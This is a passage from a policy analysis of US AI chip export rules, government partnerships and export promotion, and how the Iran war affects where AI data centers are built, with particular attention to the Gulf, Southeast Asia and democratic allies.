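Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports. BIS will consider applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. This exemption may be hard to enforce because an operator can later use the same chips to train a language model.

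The second licence requirement applies to advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft can therefore import chips for a data center in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian company building one there has to apply.

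A company that planned a data center in Malaysia in January 2025 has faced a national cap, then no location-based restriction, and then a licence requirement, within the two years a typical project takes. These changes may have discouraged some investment even in months when the rules were loose.

### Which countries the rules favor

The table compares the Diffusion Rule with the current rules for companies that are neither American nor Chinese. The restriction on Chinese customers applies everywhere.

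| Host country | Class in Nord and colleagues, end of 2025 | Under the Diffusion Rule | Licence needed since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Liberal democracy | Top tier | No |
| Brazil | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | Capped | Yes |
| Malaysia | Electoral democracy, possibly autocracy | Capped | Yes |
| Indonesia | Electoral autocracy, possibly democracy | Capped | Yes |
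| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | Capped | Yes |
| India | Electoral autocracy | Capped | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | Capped | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | Capped | Yes |

The Diffusion Rule favored only democracies, but it left out many others, including Poland and Switzerland. The current rules no longer cap those two countries, an improvement for European democracies. But the current rules also treat a closed autocracy better than two electoral democracies. The result is similar under Freedom House's ratings.

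Current policy also does less than the Diffusion Rule to keep American companies' compute in democracies. The rule's limits of 7%, 25% and 50% no longer exist, so a hyperscaler can put as much of its compute in the UAE or Malaysia as it finds profitable. The exemption for American companies gives them an advantage over local competitors in the five countries but no reason to build in a democracy. This suits people who think the owner of compute has power over it, but not people who think the host country does.

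The distinction may become less clear in the UAE. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company with mostly American investors. If G42 also moved its headquarters to the United States, it might qualify for the exemption in the other five countries, including Brazil, where Brazilian companies would still need licences.

### Diversion and other reasons for the rules

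BIS's main reason for the November rule is that Chinese companies could use rented American chips to train models for weapons design, cyberattacks or military planning. By that reasoning, a host country's suitability depends on whether its government can keep chips and computing power away from China, so a democracy with weak customs enforcement may be less suitable than an autocracy with strict controls.

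Chinese records show far more server imports from Malaysia than Malaysian records show exports to China, which is good evidence of a problem in Malaysia. That discrepancy doesn't explain why Brazil is on the list or justify trusting the UAE more than Malaysia. American intelligence agencies and members of Congress had warned about the UAE's relationship with China before the UAE was promoted, and Just Security found no sign that it made new security commitments in return.

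A Just Security article warned that the promotion would let Chinese companies rent chips freely in the UAE, because the limits on remote access had been conditions of the old licences. The November rule has since closed much of that gap by covering data centers in every country. It does not restore the other conditions the Commerce Department placed on G42, and the department now has less information about how well Emirati data centers protect AI models from theft. The Just Security article and the Carnegie model share two contributors, so they are not fully independent.

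The article also raises a possible conflict of interest. The Trump family has financial ties to G42's royal owner through a cryptocurrency business, and the November 2025 approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser bought a stake in that business for half a billion dollars. The timing does not prove that the investment influenced the decision, and the administration had other possible motives, such as rewarding the UAE for its support in the war with Iran. But the US government has published no clear test that explains why the UAE qualified and Saudi Arabia did not.

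Critics have also objected to how the November rule was written. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although BIS has to administer it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this before. The administration also put the rule into force before asking for public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

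The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of existing data centers are contestable. An operator that thought it was legally renting chips to Chinese customers may now have to decide whether to apply for a licence, end the contracts or challenge the rule. The firm expects the threshold and the treatment of linked sites to be central issues in the comments.

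Another objection is that the rule applies only to foreign data centers. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that the Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in American data centers under both Biden and Trump. The government can inspect chips in the United States and cut off customers who rent them. But a chip rented in Virginia is as useful to Chinese companies as one in Johor, so if the aim is to stop them from training advanced models, restricting only foreign data centers does not achieve it. The rule may also move some of this business to the United States, which would increase the American share of compute without reducing China's access.

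### How companies have responded

The delays in the Gulf are the clearest evidence that licences affect how much compute a country gets. The first large approvals came six months after the Gulf deals were announced. Eight months after that, only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42, according to Just Security. Humain received at least some of its chips in December 2025. These are small quantities compared with the 500,000 chips a year that the UAE was reportedly promised.

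Licensing was only one cause of the low deliveries. The Commerce Department reportedly held back approvals until the UAE acted on its promises to invest in the United States, so some of the delay was a bargaining tactic. The war with Iran disrupted shipping and construction from early 2026. Just Security also found signs that demand for the most advanced chips was weakening in the region. The UAE's promotion in July removed the licence requirement but not these other obstacles. If deliveries stay low, licences were probably not the main constraint. A sudden increase would suggest that they were, unless the war eased at the same time.

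Export controls have also changed whom Gulf companies do business with. G42 said in late 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware to protect its access to American chips. In 2024 it formed a partnership with Microsoft, with the Biden administration's support, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*. The United States later applied the same pressure more widely by requiring validated end users to stop depending on Chinese chips and networking equipment. G42's decision is good evidence that the threat of being refused a licence can make a foreign company change suppliers, although American officials continued to worry about G42's reported ties to Huawei.

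Chinese companies responded by looking for chips outside China. By January 2025, BIS was citing credible reports that they had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes American scrutiny of Megaspeed, a company that reportedly arranged deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion. Some of those chips may have gone to China. Other Chinese companies rented computing power legally. In setting a 90-day deadline for existing data centers, the US government assumed that some of them already serve Chinese customers on a significant scale.

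Export controls on China probably increased investment in Southeast Asia, as Chinese demand that data centers in China could not meet moved to places such as Malaysia. A count of chips by host country would record this as a gain for democracies, because the compute moved from a closed autocracy to a borderline democracy. However, the users were still Chinese companies.

The effects of the November rule will show how much of the region's growth depended on Chinese customers. In *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, Wang (2026) expected the rule to create more compliance work for cloud companies in Southeast Asia. An operator could respond by getting a licence, replacing its Chinese customers or staying below 12 million TPP. Singapore's government was still reviewing the rule in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore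 and Global Data Centers* (2026). If many projects in Johor stop after the February deadline while similar projects in countries with few Chinese customers continue, the rule will be a likely cause.

Companies' opinions of the Diffusion Rule are weaker evidence. BIS (2025) reports that the government received 67 public comments on it, and industry protests helped end it. Companies that sell or rent out chips have an interest in opposing caps, so their objections show that they expected the rule to cost them money, but not how many data centers they would have moved.

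Share prices could give a better estimate, because investors lose money if they misjudge a rule's effect. In an event study, researchers compare the change in a company's share price around an announcement with the change in the rest of the market. The end of the Diffusion Rule is hard to study this way because the administration dropped it on the eve of Trump's visit to the Gulf, where American companies announced their deals, so investors reacted to both pieces of news within days. The November 2026 rule has a similar problem, because Nvidia's chief executive resigned a few days before it came out. Even a clear fall in Nvidia's share price would reflect expected chip sales, not where companies would build.

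### Congress and negotiated tiers

Members of Congress want to make some of these controls harder for a president to reverse. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for a bill to bring remote access to chips under the export control statute. A law would be more stable than interim rules, though it would not by itself determine which countries should get easier access. Rogelberg reports that lawmakers have also been cracking down on smuggling. The crackdown could help honest operators in Malaysia if it persuaded BIS that the country was less risky.

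The United States could also negotiate the tiers with its partners instead of announcing them. The Diffusion Rule was a start, because a middle-tier government could have doubled its country's cap by promising to protect chips, but BIS's list of countries that had done so was still empty in February 2025. Rhodium Group points out that the rule offered these countries no way to reach the top tier. A government that tightened its customs checks and screened cloud customers would have gained some chips but stayed in the same tier as countries that did much less.

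A negotiated system could set conditions for the top tier and admit every country that met them. Host governments have customs records and inspection powers that American officials lack, so their cooperation would make diversion easier to detect. Companies could also plan around published conditions more easily than around the judgment of whichever officials were in office when their chips were ready. The November rule instead relies on threats. If a country tolerates evasion, BIS may restrict its exports to the United States or move it to a less favored group.

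Negotiations would take time, and the United States would have to give up some freedom to use chips as a bargaining tool in other disputes. Partners might disagree about how strictly to treat Chinese customers, who bring in revenue for their data centers. The hardest question would be whether to require democracy as well as security. With security conditions alone, Brazil, Poland and the UAE could all qualify for the top tier. Requiring democracy would exclude the UAE and, by V-Dem's classification, India, whose cooperation the United States also wants.

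## Partnerships between governments and export promotion

The United States has made separate deals with many governments and begun marketing American AI systems abroad, but it has not yet agreed with its partners on common conditions for chip exports. The deals can remove obstacles for a company that wants to build in another country. Most don't commit anyone to building a data center, though, and several of the largest are with Gulf autocracies.

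### What a partnership changes for a company

A company that builds a data center in another country may need its own government to license the chips, and the host government may screen the investment for security risks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies fast-track each other's AI investments through this screening. Faster screening would not help a project that is held up longer by something else, such as a five-year wait for a British grid connection.

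Public lenders can make a project cheaper to finance. The US Export-Import Bank (EXIM), which helps foreign customers buy American goods, plans to offer insurance, loan guarantees and direct loans for AI exports, according to EM360Tech. Suppose a public loan covered half of the $4.1 billion cost of a 100 MW site, at an interest rate two percentage points below what the owner would otherwise pay. If the owner repaid the loan after twelve years, it would save $41 million a year over that period. Those savings would be worth about $340 million today, roughly as much as typical American state tax breaks. A hyperscaler that can borrow cheaply or pay in cash would gain much less.

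Partner governments can also accept each other's safety tests, so that developers don't have to repeat them in every market. This makes AI cheaper to sell abroad but has little effect on where companies put the servers. A government can influence that more directly by promising to buy computing time, if it buys enough to fill much of a data center.

### Binding commitments and memoranda

In press releases, "partnership" can mean either a binding agreement or a memorandum of understanding. A company that breaks a binding agreement may have to pay a penalty or defend itself before a court or arbitrator. A memorandum of understanding usually only records what the parties intend to do, and either can drop the plan without owing the other anything.

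In 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42, took a seat on its board, and signed a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" with it. Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between the two companies, although the US and Emirati governments helped shape it. CSET reports that a joint committee is meant to check compliance every quarter, and that Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than in Emirati courts. The text is not public, but the agreement appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates. As publicly described, it sets security rules but does not require G42 to add any computing power.

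As of October 2025, CSET found no comparable agreement for Stargate UAE, the much larger campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI and other American companies. It also found none for the data centers that Amazon and Nvidia are planning with Humain in Saudi Arabia.

In the newest Gulf deal, on November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department (2026) agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate there. The deal includes rules on physical access, remote access and customer checks, and BIS is to monitor compliance. At the Carnegie model's rate of 39,000 chips per 100 MW, 300,000 chips would fill about 770 MW, though the deal doesn't require anyone to buy that many.

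### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, directing the Commerce Department to promote exports of "full-stack" American AI, meaning packages with everything a customer needs to use AI. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) divides these packages into five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for uses such as healthcare or finance. Few companies sell all five, so they have to apply to the program as consortia, each led by an American "anchor member".

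Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes the program's rollout as delayed and at times confused. Companies could apply from April 1 to June 30, 2026, and the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications. The agency aimed to decide within 60 days of finding an application complete, which would have put most decisions in September. It named the first 33 consortia on November 16. By then the administration had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence".

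The 33 consortia have only 19 anchor members between them because several companies lead more than one, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks are among them. According to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026), American trade officials offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and the consortia get priority in meetings with foreign governments, reviews of export licences and referrals to federal lenders, though they are not guaranteed a licence, a loan or a customer.

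The value of these benefits depends on the country. Faster licence reviews don't help with a sale to a German company, which doesn't need a licence for advanced chips, but could be valuable for a sale to a Saudi one. Faster reviews therefore help most in countries that the United States trusts less with its chips, and many of those countries are not democracies.

The program also has few staff and no loan budget of its own. The Foreign Commercial Service, which promotes the packages overseas, has about 200 people and is present at roughly a third of American diplomatic posts, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). EXIM had about $100 billion available to lend in September 2025, and the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) can invest up to $205 billion over six years. But both must also finance energy and mining projects,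 and DFC has never committed more than $12 billion in a year.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, proposes in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* that the two lenders reserve up to a quarter of their limits, or about $75 billion, for the program. The institute estimates that this would pay for 1.8 GW of data centers at $41 billion per gigawatt, or 3.7 GW if private investors paid half.

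Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal as an "on-demand" consortium, which needs to supply only the layers that the customer wants. This suits a company that sells only chips or only cloud services. The route is too new to have a track record, but it should make the program easier to evaluate, because officials can ask what a particular buyer would do without American help, which they can't do for a package that has no buyer yet.

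### Whether the program leads to extra deals

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn that the government may approve deals that companies would make anyway. They complain that the government gives companies little guidance on which markets matter or what foreign customers want, and so leaves the main strategic decisions to whichever consortia apply. Both also co-wrote the Carnegie paper, with a third author.

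The call for proposals supports much of this criticism. Applicants don't have to show that they need help, or even name a buyer. The call does favor markets where American involvement could "materially influence decisions" between American technology and that of a "country of concern", a legal category of foreign adversaries. This criterion partly tests whether government support would change the outcome, but officials weigh it alongside other considerations and can approve a package that fails it.

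GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) raises a similar doubt, since American AI companies already seem able to sell abroad. They might accept government help they don't need, or the government might take credit for their sales. Even the America First Policy Institute, which supports the program, thinks the program's benefits are too small to persuade large companies to make strategic investments they would otherwise avoid.

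The administration mainly argues that China also sells AI abroad, and that customers who choose Chinese systems will be hard to win back. David Fogel, the Commerce Department official responsible for global markets, told Congress that this was "a race America has to win". According to the America First Policy Institute, technology that many developers already use attracts more of them, so an early lead tends to grow. The institute cites Africa's largest smartphone company, which built Chinese AI models into its phones in 2025. It also argues that the government can impose security conditions on the exports it supports.

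The competition argument is reasonable for AI models and applications, where Chinese companies already have products that people want. It is weaker for data centers, because China makes too few advanced chips to supply many large foreign sites. The smartphone example also has little to do with where compute is located, since a phone can use a model that runs in another country.

Fogel pointed out that the 78 applications were about three times what officials had expected. That suggests companies see some value in the program, but applying costs far less than building. The EU received a similar number of expressions of interest in its gigafactories, and only about ten companies were still interested a year later.

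Sales totals are also poor evidence that export promotion works. The Commerce Department reported $428 billion in client-verified deals in 2025. A client can confirm that a deal happened and that officials helped, but it may not know whether the deal would have failed without them, and it has no reason to call their help useless.

Research on public lending is more encouraging. The institute cites a study by Matray and colleagues (2025), which estimates that each dollar of EXIM support causes $4.50 of extra American exports. That estimate is not specific to AI, and it may not apply while chips are scarce. If Nvidia can already sell every chip it makes, a loan to a buyer in Kenya mostly changes who gets the chips. A government that wants to steer compute could still find that worth paying for, even if total exports stay the same.

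Winter-Levy and Tawil admit that their advice involves a difficult choice, because the deals that most need government support are also the most likely to become "white elephants", expensive projects without enough customers. They would support deals with serious buyers in countries that could turn to either Washington or Beijing, especially where the technology would be hard to replace later. They would have the government start a deal itself only occasionally. In those cases, officials would write down what a foreign customer needs, American companies would compete to supply it, and the customer would choose the winning bid, which public lenders would then help finance.

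These remedies would probably increase additionality, but they wouldn't necessarily move compute to democracies. A country undecided between the United States and China may well be an autocracy, while a reliable democratic ally would rank lower because it would probably buy American technology anyway.

### Which buyers can take part

The buyer's form of government does not affect eligibility, although the International Trade Administration spoke of "trusted partners" and American "values" when it announced the program. Officials can approve packages for "any foreign market where designation would advance the national interest". The rules for suppliers are stricter. Companies from a country of concern can't join a consortium or work for it as subcontractors or local partners. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States, and Americans normally have to own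 at least 51% of the company behind the AI model.

A customer also doesn't have to host a data center, because the hardware layer can consist of cloud services. Salesforce's package, for example, runs on the company's existing cloud platform. A ministry in a democracy could buy such a package and use servers in another country. The program is designed to increase American companies' share of the world's AI supply, and any effect on the location of compute is incidental.

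Some governments want more control than this. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, observes that Washington offers its partners "sovereign AI" on American terms while many of them are trying to depend less on the United States. The program's one concession is that, in exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply most of the hardware or the AI models for a package sold in its home country. For example, a package for France could use Mistral's models, but a package for Germany could not.

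The order that cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026 made it harder to promote American AI abroad. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (2026) argues that the order undermined the export strategy and strengthened other countries' desire for their own AI. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), an industry representative said it had "a flavor of picking winners and losers". Companies still applied to the program, but that is little evidence that foreign governments are willing to rely on American AI.

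### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to make the AI supply chain less dependent on China. Two months earlier, China had threatened to control exports of any product containing its rare earths, a group of metals used in chips and magnets. Such controls could have let Beijing block chip production and data center construction in other countries.

More than 20 countries have signed the Pax Silica Declaration, according to the America First Policy Institute, including Britain, India, Japan, the Philippines, South Korea and the UAE. Taiwan takes part without signing. The UAE's membership shows that a country doesn't have to be a democracy to join. This makes some sense for a supply-chain group, because a mineral deposit or a shipping route is useful whoever governs the country.

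The declaration affirms the importance of reliable supply chains but doesn't oblige members to build anything. The funding is also small. In March 2026 the State Department said it would seek $250 million for minerals, infrastructure and manufacturing. In August it announced a trade program worth up to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Even if these are separate sums, they total only about 7% of the cost of one 100 MW AI data center.

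The trade program will pay for a digital system that verifies where chips, minerals and data center equipment come from, so that customs officers can clear trusted shipments faster. The system starts with a pilot in Panama, and the State Department plans to extend it to other members if the pilot succeeds. Faster customs checks would help developers whose equipment is held up at a port, but would do little to shorten the years-long wait for an electrical transformer.

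Pax Silica could make data centers easier to build everywhere by securing the materials they need, but it gives companies little reason to prefer one member over another. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call Pax Silica a good first step but worry that the administration's plans for data centers themselves focus on the Gulf.

### A coalition of democracies, and groups without the United States

Phillips-Robins and colleagues would prefer a coalition of the United States and other democracies. They don't propose a treaty organization or expect the members to agree on all AI policy. Small groups of countries would cooperate on particular problems, for example by speeding up investment screening, coordinating taxes or pooling money for infrastructure. Northern Europe and Canada could supply electricity, while investors such as Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's,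 could supply capital.

The proposal appeals to the United States because power shortages and growing local opposition make it hard to build everything at home. Allies would get investment and more influence over how companies develop AI. Companies would get more places to build, with similar rules in each. The proposal offers data center developers more than Pax Silica does, but no government has adopted it.

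Deciding which countries count as democracies would be difficult. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count India as one, and their case for the coalition's size relies on it. They calculate that the United States, its allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone, or a little under 13,000 terawatt-hours a year. Without India's 1,900 or so, the total would be about 11,000, compared with 9,500 for China in 2023. Excluding India, as V-Dem's classification would require, would leave the coalition with a much smaller lead over China, whose output is growing quickly.

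Other countries could also cooperate without the United States, as Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney has urged middle powers to do. France and the UAE are planning a joint AI data center in Europe worth more than $30 billion, with money from the Emirati investment fund MGX. If they build it, a liberal democracy will host more compute, but an autocracy will own part of it. Whether that strengthens democracies depends on how much power the host country has over a foreign owner.

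| | Pax Silica | Carnegie's proposed coalition | Middle-power groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | United States | No single country |
| Members | More than 20 signatories, including India and the UAE | US allies and other democracies, including India | Vary by project |
| Limited to democracies | No | Yes, but without a stated test | No |
| Main benefit for a data center company | More secure supplies, perhaps faster customs | Faster approvals and similar rules in several countries | Capital and sites, with less exposure to US politics |
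| Main weakness | Little effect on location | No government has adopted it | Still needs American chips |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect that groups without the United States would either be too small to compete with China or draw democracies into unequal partnerships with autocracies. Their need for American chips is also a serious limit. But American chip designers need factories in Taiwan and South Korea and machines from Japan and the Netherlands. These countries could use that dependence to bargain for more reliable access to chips and models, even if they couldn't replace American suppliers.

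### What the partnerships have delivered

Delivery is much harder to measure than promises, because agreements may count chips, gigawatts or dollars, and chips that have reached a country may not be running yet. The table shows the latest known progress of some of the main projects.

| Project | Promised | Latest known progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | First 1 GW phase to start operating in 2026; 5 GW in total | Under construction |
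| Chip imports to the UAE | Reportedly 500,000 a year | Just Security reported in August 2026 that a first batch of unknown size had reached G42 |
| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia | 500 MW, starting with 18,000 chips | Humain received at least some chips in December 2025 |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Agreement reached in November 2026 |
| Narvik, Norway | 100,000 chips | Under construction; first chips due by the end of 2026 |

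None of these entries shows how many megawatts are running. By comparison, OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, had an estimated 824 MW for its chips in November 2026. Its construction began about a year before Trump announced the Gulf deals, so a fair comparison would allow the partnerships another year. But the UAE was supposed to receive hundreds of thousands of chips in the first year. Licensing delays and the war with Iran slowed deliveries.

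The promises are sometimes inconsistent. CSET reports that the first phase of Stargate UAE would have 1 GW of power and around 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, but at the Carnegie model's rate, that many chips need only about 260 MW. At the same rate, Humain's first 18,000 chips would use less than a tenth of its planned 500 MW. A government could truthfully announce either site's opening before most of its promised capacity existed.

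Stargate UAE is part of OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI's program for developing data centers with governments, which also has projects in Norway and the United Kingdom. The Norwegian site in Narvik is planned to have as many chips as the first phase of Stargate UAE, so a partnership with a democracy doesn't have to be small. At the usual British pace, a data center approved in 2025 would open in late 2027 at the earliest, so if no site were finished in 2026, that would not by itself mean the British partnership had failed.

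America's largest agreements with Japan and South Korea bring investment into the United States. The two countries have promised at least $750 billion for projects there, many of them probably data centers or chip factories. If all of it went to AI data centers, it would pay for about 18 GW, nearly as much as the 20.4 GW at the large sites that Epoch AI tracks worldwide, but the actual amount will be much smaller. The agreements could increase the compute in democracies, but they would add to the American share, and Japan and South Korea would be paying for data centers they don't host.

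In India, by contrast, American companies are the investors. Google announced its AI hub there two months before Pax Silica began, so India's membership can't have caused the investment. Because partnerships often follow investments companies had already decided to make, a list of projects in partner countries will exaggerate what the agreements achieved.

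## Political risk, war and the response of investors

A partnership can help a data center get chips and cheap loans, but it can't protect the site from missiles. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Within days, Iranian drones had hit Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. The war has made building in the region more expensive, but the largest projects have continued, some in a different form.

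### How risk enters a project's accounts

A company can account for the risk of losing a site by raising its discount rate. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a missile destroys the site or a government seizes it, with no compensation. The company would then multiply the income it expects in year t if the site survives by 0.98^t. This has the same effect as raising a 6% discount rate to about 8.2%, because 1.06/0.98 is roughly 1.082. That increase would more than cancel the UAE's lead in the Carnegie ranking.

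Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that many commercial insurance policies exclude armed conflict, so an owner in the Gulf needs separate war cover. For a 100 MW site that costs $4.1 billion, an annual premium of 1% would be $41 million. Over twelve years, those premiums would have a present value of about $340 million, roughly as much as typical American state tax breaks.

The owner could also keep spare capacity in another country. Unlike copies of data, spare AI chips are expensive to keep. A backup equal to 10% of the site's computing equipment would cost about $270 million, although the owner could rent it out until it was needed.

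Contracts determine who bears the remaining losses. Law360's *How Iran War Is Complicating Middle East Data Center Deals* reports that negotiators are paying closer attention to force majeure clauses, which excuse a party from its obligations when an event beyond its control prevents it from meeting them. If a military strike allows a tenant to stop paying rent, the building's owner may be unable to repay its lenders. Lenders will charge more for the loan because of this risk, or refuse it. A hyperscaler that builds with its own cash doesn't need a loan, but it bears the whole loss.

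Independent courts in democracies make it harder for a government to seize a data center without compensation, but they don't protect it from missile attacks by a neighboring country. Estonia, South Korea and Taiwan are all democracies with dangerous neighbors.

### What public guarantees can do

Governments can take on part of a project's risk by insuring it themselves or backing private insurers. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz shows the limits of this. The News' *Gulf insurance costs soar 12-fold despite Trump guarantee* (2026) reported in the first week of the war that premiums had risen from 0.08% to 1% of a ship's hull value. By mid-March they were about 5%, according to Bloomberg's *Shipping Insurance Costs to Cross Hormuz Soar After Ship Attacks* (2026). The United States later set up a $40 billion reinsurance facility, which insures the insurers, with support from companies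 such as Chubb and AIG. Recamara's *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles* (2026) reported that premiums were still near record highs in late June.

Premiums might have been even higher without the American support. But a guarantee doesn't make an attack less likely, so it can only keep insurance available or move the cost to taxpayers.

Insuring data centers in this way would take far more money. A single 1 GW campus costs about $41 billion, slightly more than the entire shipping facility, and unlike a ship, it can't be moved when fighting starts. Research by the insurance broker Howden found that war, natural disasters and liability claims are clustering in ways that individual insurance programs don't capture (Rosanes 2026, *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped*). If the same insurer covers the building,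 the chips and the tenants' lost income, one attack could lead to claims on all three.

A smaller subsidy is more realistic. If a government paid half of a 1% premium, the owner of a 100 MW site would gain about $170 million over twelve years, nearly as much as it would from avoiding a three-month delay. The subsidy would help democracies such as South Korea or Poland attract compute, but in Abu Dhabi it would remove one of the UAE's few disadvantages compared with Canada or Finland.

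### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The March attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Amazon said that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water used to suppress the fires caused further damage. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again, Just Security reports.

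Six months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not recover some customers' data. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that the Bahrain region was effectively offline and that data stored only in one of the three UAE "availability zones" was lost. Most customers had already moved their work to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

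Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones so that a fire or power failure in one leaves the others running. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that this doesn't protect customers when an attack destroys several facilities in the same region. They need a copy farther away, often in another country, which strict data-residency rules may forbid. These rules may therefore make data less safe in a war. Estonia avoids this problem by keeping backups in Luxembourg.

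Amazon opened these regions in 2019 and 2022 for general cloud computing, so they are only a partial guide to what would happen to an AI campus. A developer can save copies of a half-trained model abroad and resume training later, but it would need other chips, which are scarce. Six months offline would cost a full 100 MW site in the Carnegie model nearly $1.2 billion in revenue.

### Carnegie's war scenarios

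In the Carnegie model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a UAE data center is worth 3.5% more than an American one without the war. It is worth 1.7% less if the war is short and 7.8% less if the war is prolonged. The prolonged war puts the UAE in sixth place out of ten.

Their assumptions are simple enough to check roughly. The table applies them to a 100 MW site that costs $4.1 billion, a third of it for the building and power supply. It uses the 6% discount rate and assumes the owner pays the premium for twelve years.

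| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 6 months: $290 million | 1 year: $570 million |
| War insurance, per year | 0.5% of capital spending: $170 million in total | 1%: $340 million in total |
| Extra cost of building and power supply | 10%: $140 million | 20%: $270 million |
| Sum | $600 million | $1,180 million |
| Loss implied by Carnegie's results | About $520 million | About $1,130 million |

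The sums are slightly higher than Carnegie's results, probably because they ignore tax. Delay accounts for almost half of the loss in both scenarios.

Insurance is the least certain part. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. This 5% rate is at least five times the rate in their scenarios. If a data center had to pay it for twelve years, the premiums alone would cost about $1.7 billion in today's money, and the UAE would fall much further behind. But Bloomberg reported the same rate for oil tankers, and the price of insuring ships during the worst weeks of a war is a poor guide to the price of long-term cover for a building.

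By late 2026 the war was no longer short. Nakhoul's *Analysis-Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* (2026) reports that American and Iranian officials announced a deal in mid-June, but fighting resumed in July. Arab News' *Leaders at Doha Forum voice frustration* (2026) reports that it was still going on in early December. The prolonged scenario's higher insurance and construction costs therefore seem more realistic, although its one-year delay may not be. Without any delay, the same calculation would put the UAE about 2.6% behind the United States.

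In the model, a data center would be worth more than $9 billion even after a loss of 7.8%, so the scenarios are consistent with projects going ahead during the war.

### What investors did

The danger was well known when American companies announced their Gulf deals in 2025. Drone strikes had disrupted nearly half of Saudi Arabia's oil production in 2019. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, written shortly before the war, warned that Iran and its allies could also target data centers, their power supplies and undersea cables. Companies that found this risk unacceptable had presumably stayed away, so the ones still in the Gulf were probably harder to deter than most.

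In March, DGA Group's *Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers tested* (2026) reported no significant capital flight in the war's second week and predicted that most American and Gulf investors would still consider the risk manageable. DGA Group advises companies on doing business abroad, and two weeks was too short to judge. But its forecast has held up fairly well for projects already under way.

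Stargate UAE, the first 1 GW of the planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, is the most important of these. Construction of this $30 billion phase began in 2025. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

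In September, sources told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the rest of the campus. The government would probably spread data centers across the country instead of building them all on one site. It was considering putting some underground, and those with the most sensitive data inside mountains. The new design also includes interceptors against drones and missiles. Reuters could not determine how much the changes would add to the cost or the construction time. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

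By early December, workers had finished two buildings for the campus's first 200 MW and were starting to test their power, cooling and other systems, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The 200 MW was due to come online in 2026, so the project was close to schedule, but the capacity was not yet in operation. The same G42 subsidiary was also preparing to hand over a 100 MW data center in Ajman, another emirate, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026).

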